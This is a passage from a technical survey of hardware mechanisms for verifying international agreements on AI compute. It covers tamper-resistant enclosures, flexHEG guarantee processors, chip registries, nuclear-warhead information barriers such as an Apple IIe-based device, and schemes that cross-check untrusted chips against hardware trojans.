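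Petrie and Aarne match the protection to the adversary. A covert cheat wants to keep the benefits of the agreement, so the risk that an inspector will find a broken seal may be enough to deter it. An overt cheat doesn't mind being caught as long as the machines keep working, so stopping it takes a tamper response that disables the chip before anyone can bypass its rules. The response can go as far as physical destruction, which *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, reports testing on an AI chip.

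A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from tiny, random differences between manufactured parts. The device recreates the key only when needed, so a thief who scans the device while it is switched off finds no stored key. Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF from a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting through the wall would change the mesh's electrical properties and so destroy the key. But recreating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks, and the key is exposed inside the chip whenever the chip uses it.

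Radio waves can monitor the inside of a whole computer, because a probe or a moved part changes how they reflect. An early design assumed that no attacker could predict this change. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might practise on a copy or simulation of the enclosure.

| Protection | Adversary it should stop | Main weakness |
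|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | A covert cheat who expects inspections | It does nothing until someone looks, and experts can defeat some seals |
| Tamper response | An overt cheat, or a thief after the keys | It needs power at all times, and a false alarm can ruin an expensive chip |
| PUF | Someone who scans or opens a device to copy its key | The key is exposed while in use |
| Certified enclosure | Thieves and dishonest staff with good equipment | Nobody outside knows what it would cost a state to break |
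| Guarded site | Anyone who needs time alone with the machine | Protection ends when the guards leave |

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for such modules. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest rating, all made by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, which is a problem for rivals because neither side should have to trust a secret design. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

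That cost matters more for some agreements than for others, depending on how many chips a cheat would have to alter. If opening one enclosure without leaving a trace costs $100,000, a cheat who needs 10,000 altered AI chips would have to spend $1 billion. Forging the reports of a single checking chip would cost only $100,000, so that chip needs the strongest protection.

Guards and cameras are cruder than sensors, but rivals understand them better. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats access control, guarding and inspection as a prerequisite, and never relies on seals, PUFs or signing keys as the only defence. Without examining the silicon, guards can confirm that technicians have installed and wired the right devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the seals and constant video that inspectors use for nuclear material, since data centres already have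 cameras. It is much harder to break thousands of seals unseen than to break one.

### flexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine a protected enclosure with a processor that checks what the owner does with an AI chip. Dalrymple came up with the idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a series of reports for ARIA, a British research agency. The hardware would serve as a trusted third party where no government or organisation could.

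A **guarantee processor** would be a small, open-source processor beside the AI chip that checks the chip's work against agreed rules and signs the result. It could certify that a training run stayed below a computation limit without revealing exactly how much computation the run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to build it from open designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose main processor is Ibex.

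Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the 192 identical computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would need about half a percent as much computing power as the whole chip. By repeating randomly chosen results, it could catch an AI chip that often misreports its work.

If the AI chip has 80 billion transistors, half a percent of it (1/192) is more than 400 million transistors, and a processor that size would be far harder to prove correct or inspect than Ibex. Petrie and Aarne accept that a weaker processor might be enough. For extra assurance, they suggest scanning random samples or having processors from several manufacturers vote on each result.

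A secure enclosure could hold a single AI chip, a server, or a whole rack. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall without giving an attacker a way in. Opening the enclosure for repairs also undermines the evidence that nobody has tampered with it. If each chip has a 5 percent chance of needing repair in a given year, an enclosure with 72 chips has a 97 percent chance of needing at least one repair that year. Larger enclosures would therefore need spare chips so that they could keep working after a failure without being opened.

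An interlock is a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already proposed that the chip be unable to load any instruction that had not gone through the checking processor. With an interlock, the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports of what it receives and sends.

The device's position determines how much traffic it can monitor and how fast it must be. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to about 11 percent of the chip's. Encrypting the links between neighbouring chips would take 3 percent, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take 0.5 percent. They favour the network card because data-centre owners can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. But a network card can't monitor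 everything that happens inside a server. It can request data from the AI chip's memory, though a skilled cheat might make the server return false data.

Interlocks could enforce a limit on the computation behind a model, even when thousands of chips contribute. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip (2,000 for A and 1,000 for B) and sends the whole list with the data. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip, so the total is the correct 3,000. A list for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

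A cheat could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. The interlock could require an auditor's approval for large imports, or delay them by three months. With that delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

**The update rule.** The rules will need to change, so the guarantee processor would accept new software if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. Important changes could require more signatures than small ones. An update could also change who has to sign the next one, so a majority might remove the minority from the list of signers. If the system only provides evidence, owners can install updates when they like, because each report identifies the version in use. To enforce new rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working unless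 its owner installs an update about every three months.

With only two rivals, either side can rewrite the rules alone if this rule requires one signature, but if it requires both, either side can refuse to sign and the other's chips will stop working once the deadline passes. Petrie and Aarne propose a minimum, reduced-speed level of service that nobody can revoke. But if someone finds a security flaw in that minimum version, nobody can fix it without the owner's cooperation.

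*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a related design, with thousands of independent security blocks in each AI chip, each checking for a valid licence. The redundancy should make the off-switch very hard to disable, even for an attacker who can alter the chip.

### How soon, and what exists

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading AI chips. Those chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. That adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers had started immediately, they would have finished in about late 2028 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne thought deployment could take two to four years if flexHEG proved easy to fit to existing hardware. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre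 construction.

The known prototypes cover only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures an AI chip's power use in detail, which could expose a false account of its workload. A team listed in PL Network's directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that enforces rules. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement posted on LessWrong by jonathan h. Neither statement comes with test results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a scheme in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, and it was still unclear what should happen if one party failed to respond.

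Simple attestation and guarded sites are therefore much closer to use than full flexHEG. They can provide evidence about past work, which is enough for many agreements. A promise about future work is harder to secure because the hardware has to prevent its owner from breaking the promise later.

### Computers that nobody declared

Even perfect attestation would cover only the computers that the prover has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that monitors everything entering and leaving a declared data centre, and treats undeclared computers as a separate problem. Inspectors have to find those computers by other means.

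One approach is a chip registry, in which the factory would record every AI chip's serial number and public key, and each sale would add the new owner and location. Inspectors could occasionally send every registered chip a random number and expect a signed reply. The owner of a chip that didn't reply would have to produce it or prove that it no longer exists. The tables of public keys that Petrie and Aarne propose could serve as a starting point.

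A reply shows that a chip exists but not where it is. Petrie and colleagues propose using trusted landmarks to check its location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a landmark receives a reply within a thousandth of a second of sending its request, the chip that signed the reply must be within 150 kilometres of the landmark. This works only if the signing key can't leave the chip, which again depends on physical protection.

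Small gaps in a registry can matter. Suppose it lists a million chips and their owners can't account for 1 percent. If each of the 10,000 missing chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. The registry must be nearly complete, and inspectors need to investigate even routine explanations for missing chips, such as breakage and loss.

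Supply-chain records provide a cross-check on a chip registry. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the high-bandwidth memory that all the leading chips need. If every chip uses eight memory units and the factories have shipped 8.2 million units, there could be up to 1,025,000 chips. If the registry lists only a million, as many as 25,000 could be missing from it, though some of the memory may still be in warehouses. Some of the tools for this kind of tracking are already in commercial use. A guide from NIST, the US standards agency, lists products from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel for verifying a computer's components and tracing its supply chain.

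These methods work best for chips made after an agreement begins. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Inspectors would have to reconstruct those chips' history from sales records, and they would have no records for chips a factory made in secret. Petrie and Aarne expect national intelligence agencies to help look for cheating, as they already do in arms control.

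## Using only chips simple enough to inspect

Proving a chip's design correct, checking its manufacture and protecting it from its owner all get easier as the chip gets smaller. Two rivals could therefore agree to rely only on chips that both can inspect completely, and accept that these will be slow. This approach has been tried longest in nuclear arms control. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have been trying to build a measuring device that needs to do only a little arithmetic and that two hostile states would both trust.

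### The information barrier

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead. The plutonium or uranium inside emits gamma rays whose energies depend on the materials, their amounts and their arrangement. Measuring those energies can confirm that the warhead is genuine, but it also reveals much about the design, which every nuclear state guards closely.

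An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country (the prover) has to trust the device not to leak the measurement, and the inspector (the verifier) has to trust it not to pass a fake. Arms-control specialists call the host's check of the device certification and the inspector's check authentication. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes both as making sure the equipment has the agreed functions and no others.

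Early designs put a filter between the detector and the computer that analysed the data. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues explain in *Trusted Processor* that a weak filter lets secrets through, while a strong one removes so much data that the result becomes unreliable. Later designs analyse all the data inside a sealed box and release a single bit.

The box can work in two ways. An attribute system checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template system compares the item with a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Templates allow a simpler detector and take minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

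### Thirty years of prototypes

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, list the computers inside the main prototypes.

| Device | Developer | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, US, from the late 1980s | Intel 186 and a reconfigurable chip | Custom |
| AMS/IB | US researchers, for a joint initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Intel 386 and 486, in five computers | DOS and Windows |
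| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, US | 586 | DOS and custom programs |
| UK-Norway device | British and Norwegian teams, from 2007 | 8-bit microcontroller at 16 MHz | Custom, open source |
| IBX | Kütt and Glaser's own team, 2015 | ARM processor at 866 MHz and reconfigurable logic | Linux |

Few of the designers achieved the simplicity that nearly all of them wanted. The original TRIS relied on an analyser outside its protected case, and one of its logic chips contained data that the software check didn't cover. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010) describes both problems and how Sandia fixed them in a second version, which it completed in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a third version.

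The UK-Norway project was unusually open, partly because Britain could not share warhead data with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* explains that the teams used radioactive cobalt as a stand-in. The teams published the circuit diagrams and software, but the device still depended on a modern commercial microcontroller.

Kryukov and most of his co-authors worked at VNIITF, a Russian weapons laboratory. After evaluating a trusted processor built by Sandia, VNIITF began designing its own. It worried most about hidden switches, meaning anything that lets a device give correct results in tests and false ones in real use. The laboratory could rule them out in software by using no operating system, writing everything in assembly language and reading every instruction. It could not rule them out in hardware, because chip manufacturers'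 public documents don't show the actual silicon, and even with full documents nobody could quickly check a chip against them. Kryukov and colleagues wrote that, in the worst case, the components might together contain a "shadow processor".

VNIITF therefore tried to keep anyone from turning on a hidden switch. A metal housing would block outside signals, and opening it during a measurement would erase the memory. The circuit boards would have only two layers, so inspectors could see every connection. Each result would appear after a fixed time, so its timing could not leak information. The designers rejected noise generators, which can mask a device's radio emissions, because neither side would trust an extra transmitter in the box.

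Shielding can't stop a trigger that needs no outside signal. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, planted malicious code that switched on at a time of day when the host would know an inspection was due. They caught it by running the device with random settings, including false clock times, before and after the tampering and comparing the results. They also caught code that responded to the count rate. But they point out that malicious code could activate only when the detector recognises weapons-grade material, so a test with an ordinary radioactive source would never trigger it. Geelhood (2001), in *Design guidelines for authentication*, had already concluded that authentication requires full openness about the hardware and software.

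Ownership makes this harder. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes the TRIS manual as saying that the host must provide the equipment, because protecting the host's secrets comes first. The inspector then has to authenticate a machine that a rival supplied. Buying the equipment from a shop doesn't solve this, since Brotz counts it as belonging to whoever last had sole control of it.

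No information barrier has yet satisfied both sides. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) mentions one partial success. The United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

Governments have also never had to decide whether a barrier was good enough. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. It allowed inspectors to use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another. Thirty years without an accepted device is good evidence that the problem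 is hard, but states that badly wanted a treaty might have accepted one of the prototypes.

### An Apple IIe that recognises plutonium

Kütt and Glaser built their device, IBX II, from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz. They added two circuit cards of their own design. One supplies high voltage to a standard gamma-ray detector, and the other turns the detector's pulses into numbers.

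1. A gamma ray hits the detector and produces a voltage pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy. The second card measures the height and passes it to the 6502 as a number from 0 to 255. This takes about 50 millionths of a second.
2. The 6502 counts how often each number occurs, and stops after 262,144 gamma rays. At 2,000 a second, a typical rate for an inspection, this takes a little over two minutes.
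3. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector and emit gamma rays of a known energy. The program finds them in the data and uses them to correct the energy scale.
4. The program combines the 256 counts into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a chi-squared test. If *Mᵢ* is the measured count in bin *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count, the program calculates

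χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

adding up all 12 bins. Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one bin. A measurement of 10,100 adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the total, which is ordinary random variation. A measurement of 10,600 adds 36. The two sides would agree in advance on the highest total that still counts as a pass.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device by measuring a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of totals were clearly separate. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. It compares 12 numbers, which takes far less computing power than picking out individual peaks in a detailed measurement, for which VNIITF had wanted a processor capable of 100 million calculations a second.

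Glaser and colleagues later tested the method on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium. They set the limit at 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in 1,000 measurements, and the ball passed all 100 times. This shows that the device accepts a genuine item but leaves open whether it would reject a good fake.

They also moved the template from electronic memory to a punched card that holds 512 bits. The measurements use 288 bits and a checksum uses 16. The host fills the other 208 however it likes, which keeps an inspector from finding the secret by trying every plausible template. Before each inspection, the device reads the card and displays its hash, so the inspector can tell whether the host has swapped cards. To reveal part of the template later, the host can cover the card with a mask that leaves only some of the holes visible.

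### Old chips and counterfeit chips

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such old hardware. First, it is thousands or even millions of times less capable than modern electronics, which makes a backdoor very hard to hide. Second, it is implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw that could defeat a device nobody had yet imagined, and that nobody has noticed it since.

The first reason applies well to elaborate attacks but less well to small ones. A 6502 has no spare room for a shadow processor, and an inspector could read all 4,000 bytes of the program. But changing a single instruction could turn every "fail" into a "pass", so the inspectors would still have to read the program and check that the device is running the version they read.

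Both reasons also assume that the chip is a 6502 from that period, and the label is poor evidence of this. *6502 Primer*, a guide for hobbyists, warns that counterfeit parts turn up on eBay "all the time". In *Fake chips I got stung*, a restorer describes buying what looked like a newer, low-power version of the 6502. The printing came off with acetone, a tester identified the chip as an ordinary 6502, and it was dated after the supposed maker had stopped using that brand. *Inside a counterfeit 8086 processor* (2020) describes a chip that looked like a 1978 Intel processor from the outside, but its owner opened it and found that it was counterfeit.

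A government could do much better than these sellers, who only wanted money. The 6502's silicon measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres, and a modern factory can fit about 1.7 billion transistors into that area. That is enough for a powerful computer that imitates a 6502 perfectly until it detects a warhead. A company also still manufactures 6502s, so even a real one may be new.

The support cards are another weakness. Kütt and Glaser designed them for this purpose, so the argument from age doesn't cover them. The converter on the second card handles every pulse before the 6502 does, so a rigged converter could falsify the measurement, and checking the processor wouldn't reveal it. Kütt and Glaser published the circuit diagrams and suggest that simple parts could replace the commercial high-voltage module, but the converter would still need its own inspection.

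Inspecting the 6502 is quite practical. *Archaeology* magazine reports that the chip's designer no longer knows where the original drawing is, but enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs, and others have built a working copy out of individual transistors. Each side could repeat this work with its own samples. Photographing the silicon requires removing the package, which takes very hot acid if the package is plastic, according to NESdev Wiki's *The reverse engineering process*. For the remaining chips, inspectors would have to rely on sampling or X-rays. Laboratory X-ray microscopes can show details about a hundred times smaller than the chip's 8-micron features.

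Simplicity is therefore a better reason to trust a chip than age. If both sides can check every transistor, it doesn't matter how old the chip is. Rivals could manufacture a new chip on an old process node instead of buying old chips.

### A barrier without a processor

Kowitt and colleagues think old computers "ease but do not eliminate" the problem, because somebody still has to authenticate the stored software. Their device has no software and consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to hold.

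The device fires short pulses of neutrons at the object, and the slower neutrons arrive later at a detector on the other side. Uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, absorbs neutrons that would arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 millionths of a second and then, for comparison, between 95 and 105, where uranium absorbs few. It blocks everything else and shows the count on a row of lights.

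The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium used as a fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Only 15 of the parts carry the detector's raw signal, so the host can focus its inspection on those. A uranium sheet of undisclosed thickness in the beam hides the warhead's composition even from someone who reads the counts.

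This analysis does not cover the detector, its power supply or the neutron generator. Kowitt and colleagues have also not yet tested fakes that differ in shape. Changing what the device measures means physically adjusting or rebuilding the circuit.

They also describe a way to check the equipment. The inspecting side supplies *n* copies, and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 0.5 percent for 20 copies. This is the chance that the host keeps both bad copies if there are exactly two. But one leaking copy may be enough to steal a secret, and a single bad copy escapes inspection with probability 2/*n*, or 10 percent for 20 copies. The host would need 200 copies to reduce that to 1 percent, which is affordable only because the parts are cheap.

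### What simplicity costs

An information barrier handles a few thousand numbers a second. AI needs vastly more, and Harack and colleagues expect inspectable chips to fall furthest behind in AI processors and the network hardware that connects them. They give no figures, but a rough estimate is possible for multiply-adds, the basic step of matrix multiplication. It rests on these assumptions:

- A modern AI chip has 800 square millimetres of silicon with 100 million transistors on each. It runs at 2 GHz, uses 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ eight-bit multiply-adds a second. The newest chips do more, which would raise the numbers of older chips in proportion.
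- A 6502 uses half a watt. It has no multiplication instruction, so it has to build each product from shifts and additions, and a multiply-add takes 200 clock ticks.
- The 130- and 28-nanometre chips have the same area and the same kind of circuit as the modern one. Their densities come from the cell counts on the 90- and 28-nanometre chips that Puschner and colleagues inspected, scaled to 130 nanometres in the first case, with six transistors per cell.
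- A chip's output is proportional to its number of transistors times its clock speed. The energy of each operation is proportional to the length of the wires times the square of the voltage, which is 1.2 volts at 130 nanometres, 0.9 at 28 and 0.75 on the modern chip.

| | 6502 | 130 nm | 28 nm | Modern AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 253 | 620,000 | 9.2 million | 100 million |
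| Clock speed | 1 MHz | 200 MHz | 1 GHz | 2 GHz |
| Energy per multiply-add (trillionths of a joule) | 100 million | 23 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Chips needed to match one AI chip | 200 billion | 1,600 | 22 | 1 |
| Power needed to match it | 100 gigawatts | 23 kilowatts | 3.3 kilowatts | 0.7 kilowatts |

Kütt and Glaser cite an estimate that factories have made up to ten billion 6502 processors. All of them together would do about 5 percent of the work of one AI chip.

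The 130-nanometre column is more relevant, because Huang's infrared camera can still pick out individual cells at that size. Replacing the 10,000 AI chips in a data centre would take 16 million 130-nanometre chips and raise the power used for computing from 7 megawatts to about 230. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. They leave out memory and the traffic between chips, which would widen the gap. A chip built only for multiply-adds might do better.

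At 28 nanometres the penalty is much smaller, but checking individual cells takes an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

### Jobs for a slow chip

A checking chip has much less to do than the AI chip beside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a separate processor for monitoring, and adds that a fast processor that both sides trust may be hard to design.

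The times below assume that a 6502 needs a million clock ticks to hash one block of data and 500 million to check a digital signature. The 130-nanometre chip checks a signature in 10 million ticks and has a dedicated circuit for SHA3-512, the hash function that Glaser and colleagues chose. SHA3-512 processes each 72-byte block in 24 rounds, and the circuit completes one round per tick.

| Task | 6502 | 130-nm chip |
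|---|---|---|
| Compare two hashes | A thousandth of a second | Under a millionth of a second |
| Hash a punched card | 1 second | About a ten-millionth of a second |
| Check a digital signature | 8 minutes | A twentieth of a second |
| Hash a one-terabyte neural network | 440 years | 28 minutes |
| Repeat one second of an AI chip's work | 6,300 years | 27 minutes |

Even a 6502 can compare hashes and check an occasional signature. A 130-nanometre chip can also confirm that a file contains the approved neural network, which would take a few minutes with several hashing circuits working in parallel.

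Neither chip is useful for training or running a large model. A small chip also can't do jobs that have to keep pace with the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne wanted their guarantee processor to have about half a percent of an AI chip's computing power. At 130 nanometres, that would take about eight chips, each as large as the biggest AI processors. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic between the AI chip and its memory would need 11 percent of the AI chip's computing power, which would take nearly 180 of these chips.

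Hashing the network also fails to show that the AI chip is running it. The owner can give the simple chip the approved file, get a correct hash, and then load a different file into the AI chip. To detect the swap, the simple chip needs evidence about the AI chip's results that it can check quickly, such as a short cryptographic proof.

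## Cross-checking chips that the parties do not trust

Rivals who can't agree on one chip could each use their own. To get the hash of a file, for example, each side computes it on a computer it built itself, and they accept the answer only if the two results match. Either computer may be rigged, but they would accept a false hash only if both were rigged to produce the same one, which rivals are unlikely to arrange.

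Aircraft designers use this method against accidental faults. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Boeing 777's main flight computer, which runs each calculation on three processors and uses the majority result.

Agreement between chips is good evidence that a result is correct, but it does much less to keep a secret. Suppose three suppliers make one chip each, every chip has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a trojan, and all the bad chips collude. A majority vote gives a wrong result only if at least two chips are bad, which has a 2.8 percent chance of happening. But if every chip holds a copy of the secret, one bad chip is enough to leak it, and the chance of a leak is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single chip. If engineers instead split the secret so that nobody can reconstruct it without all three chips, the chance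 falls to 0.1 percent.

### Voting on every step

*SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a prototype from Australia's defence research agency. It has 30 copies of a small processor on one reconfigurable chip, in ten groups of three. The processors in the active group run the same program in step, and a voting circuit compares every request they make to read or write memory. If at least two requests match, the circuit passes them on. If all three differ, it blocks them and resets the processors. The voting doesn't slow the program down. The trusted circuitry uses 1,096 of the chip's small logic tables, compared with 2,516 for one processor, so it is easier to check than the processors.

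The vote stops a lone trojan from writing secrets to memory, but not from sending them out by radio. Beaumont and colleagues therefore move the program from one group of processors to another as it runs, so that no processor handles much of it. They tested this on the part of the AES cipher that expands a 128-bit key into a series of keys, switching groups after every 32 bits. No processor held more than 32 bits at a time, or more than 32 consecutive bits.

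This protection is weaker than it sounds. The expansion generates 40 such pieces, so with ten groups each processor handles about four. A trojan that stored all the pieces its processor handled would have as many bits as the original key, and trojans in different groups could pool their pieces. Mavroudis and colleagues object that such designs don't protect secrets because they merely replicate the computation. They overlook the switching, but they are right that the secrets remain exposed.

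All 30 processors in the prototype were identical, so voting would not have exposed a trojan in their shared design. Beaumont and colleagues assumed that a real system would use processors from independent design teams and factories, all built to the same specification. A year later they conceded that such variants are hard to buy. In *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013), they used three quite different kinds of processor, each running its own translation of the program. The voting circuit compares only their requests to a shared memory, because the processors no longer run in step. Programmers must make every version issue the same requests in the same order. Even then, Beaumont and colleagues point out, the processors can agree on an incorrect output.

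Petrie and Aarne suggest that flexHEG could use guarantee processors from three manufacturers and have them vote, but they warn that this could make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the AI chip. If all three must agree before the chip can run, any one manufacturer can shut it down by having its processor withhold its vote. Requiring only two votes prevents that, but if two rivals each supply one processor, the manufacturer of the third decides every dispute between them.

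### Chips that cannot recognise a test

*Trojan-resilience without cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trojans that activate after a fixed number of uses, called time bombs, from those that wait for a particular input, called cheat codes. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) had already shown how to make a circuit resist such trojans by combining tests with secret-splitting. *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) then reported building the core of such a circuit. The design allows a single dishonest manufacturer to make all the chips except a small trusted one, the master.

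1. The master splits each input into random-looking shares and distributes them among a group of three untrusted chips. None of the three sees the input, so an attacker can't deliver a cheat code to them.
2. The three chips compute on their shares, exchanging messages only through the master, which then combines their answers.
3. Several groups do the same job, and the master takes the majority result.
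4. Before any of this, a trusted tester runs each group a random number of times, up to a limit *t*, and checks every answer. The shares look random in tests and in real use, so the chips can't tell which is which.

A time bomb succeeds only if it goes off after the tests end, and its designer can't know when that will be. If the circuit does *n* real computations and has λ groups, the probability of a wrong output is at most

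(4*n*/*t*)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The exponent is there because about half the groups have to go wrong together. With 13 groups it is 7, so adding groups quickly makes failure very unlikely.

Bronchain and colleagues built a test board with one group and a master. It cost $120 and encrypted 2.4 million bits a second with AES. They estimate that with faster connections, 13 groups costing $640 could encrypt a billion bits after seven days of testing, with less than a 1 in 2⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. The master would need about 340 logic gates, a seventh as many as a very compact AES circuit.

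Nearly all the overhead is in testing. For those figures, the formula requires about 27,000 test runs for every real one. At the projected speed, encrypting a billion bits takes about half a minute, so half a minute of use requires a week of testing. Dziembowski's group corrected the statement of one of its theorems in 2020, after these figures came out, so they are best treated as approximate. The guarantee does not cover trojans that use physical signals such as radio.

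### Splitting a key among smart cards

Myst, a system that Mavroudis and colleagues built, performs much better because it protects only cryptographic keys. Its board holds 120 tamper-resistant smart cards. A group of cards creates each private key together, and no card ever holds the whole key.

This works because the arithmetic can be divided. Suppose three cards hold shares *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, which add up to the private key *x*. To decrypt a message, somebody has to multiply *x* by a value *C* that comes with the message. Since

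*xC* = *x*₁*C* + *x*₂*C* + *x*₃*C*,

each card can multiply *C* by its own share, and adding the three answers gives the right result. The cards have to take one precaution when they create a key. Each of them first sends the others a hash of its contribution to the public key, and reveals the contribution only after all the hashes have arrived. Otherwise a bad card could wait to see the other contributions and then choose its own so that it knew the combined private key.

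Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing 517. Sharing the work among ten cards instead of one slowed them by less than 1 percent, because the cards work simultaneously. The signing figure leaves out a preparatory step that the cards did in advance. Creating a key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each added card. With the cards in 40 groups of three, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

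The key is safe as long as at least one card in its group is honest. If each card is bad with independent probability *p*, a group of *k* cards protects the key with probability 1 − *pᵏ*. Bronchain and colleagues object that there is no accepted way to estimate *p*, and that independent factories are hard to find in large numbers. A single bad card can also block the whole group by refusing to work. The owner can avoid this by requiring only two cards out of a group of three, but then two bad cards can steal the key.

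| | *SAFER PATH* | Trojan-resilient circuits | Myst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted chips | 30 processors, in groups of three | 39 in the projected version, in groups of three | 120 smart cards, in groups of up to ten |
| What users must trust | The voting and switching circuit | The master and the tester | The operator, who chooses the cards and their software |
| Assumption about suppliers | Most processors in a group are honest | All may be dishonest | At least one card in a group is honest |
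| Correct results | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, for a limited number of uses | A bad card can stop the work |
| Safe secrets | Only partly | Yes, unless chips use physical signals | Yes, unless every card in a group colludes |
| Main overhead | Three processors for one job, plus switching | About 27,000 tests per use | One extra card for each extra share |

Myst is designed for one owner who wants protection from suppliers, but two rivals could adapt it to sign their joint reports. If each rival supplied one card and signing a report required the key shares on both, the verifier couldn't invent a violation alone, and the prover couldn't forge a clean report without breaking into the verifier's card.

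Splitting a whole neural network's work in this way would add far more overhead than splitting a signature, because most computations don't divide so neatly and the chips have to keep exchanging messages. On the board that Bronchain and colleagues built, encrypting one AES block took 2,140 clock cycles, while an ordinary AES circuit needed 11. For AI, rivals therefore need a method that lets each computer have access to the secrets but controls everything it can send out.

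### Glass between the two sides

Cankaya proposes such a method for AI data centres in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. The draft recommends that researchers give low priority to any general-purpose processor or AI chip that two rival states would both have to trust. Its reasons include that the arms-control laboratories have failed to agree on anything beyond extremely simple chips, and that doping trojans are hard to find.

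A trustworthy processor wouldn't be enough, because data reaches it through an optical receiver, which contains its own complicated chip for turning light into bits. Securing the supply chain for such parts takes years, even when only one government has to trust them, but Cankaya wants equipment that rivals could install within weeks or months.

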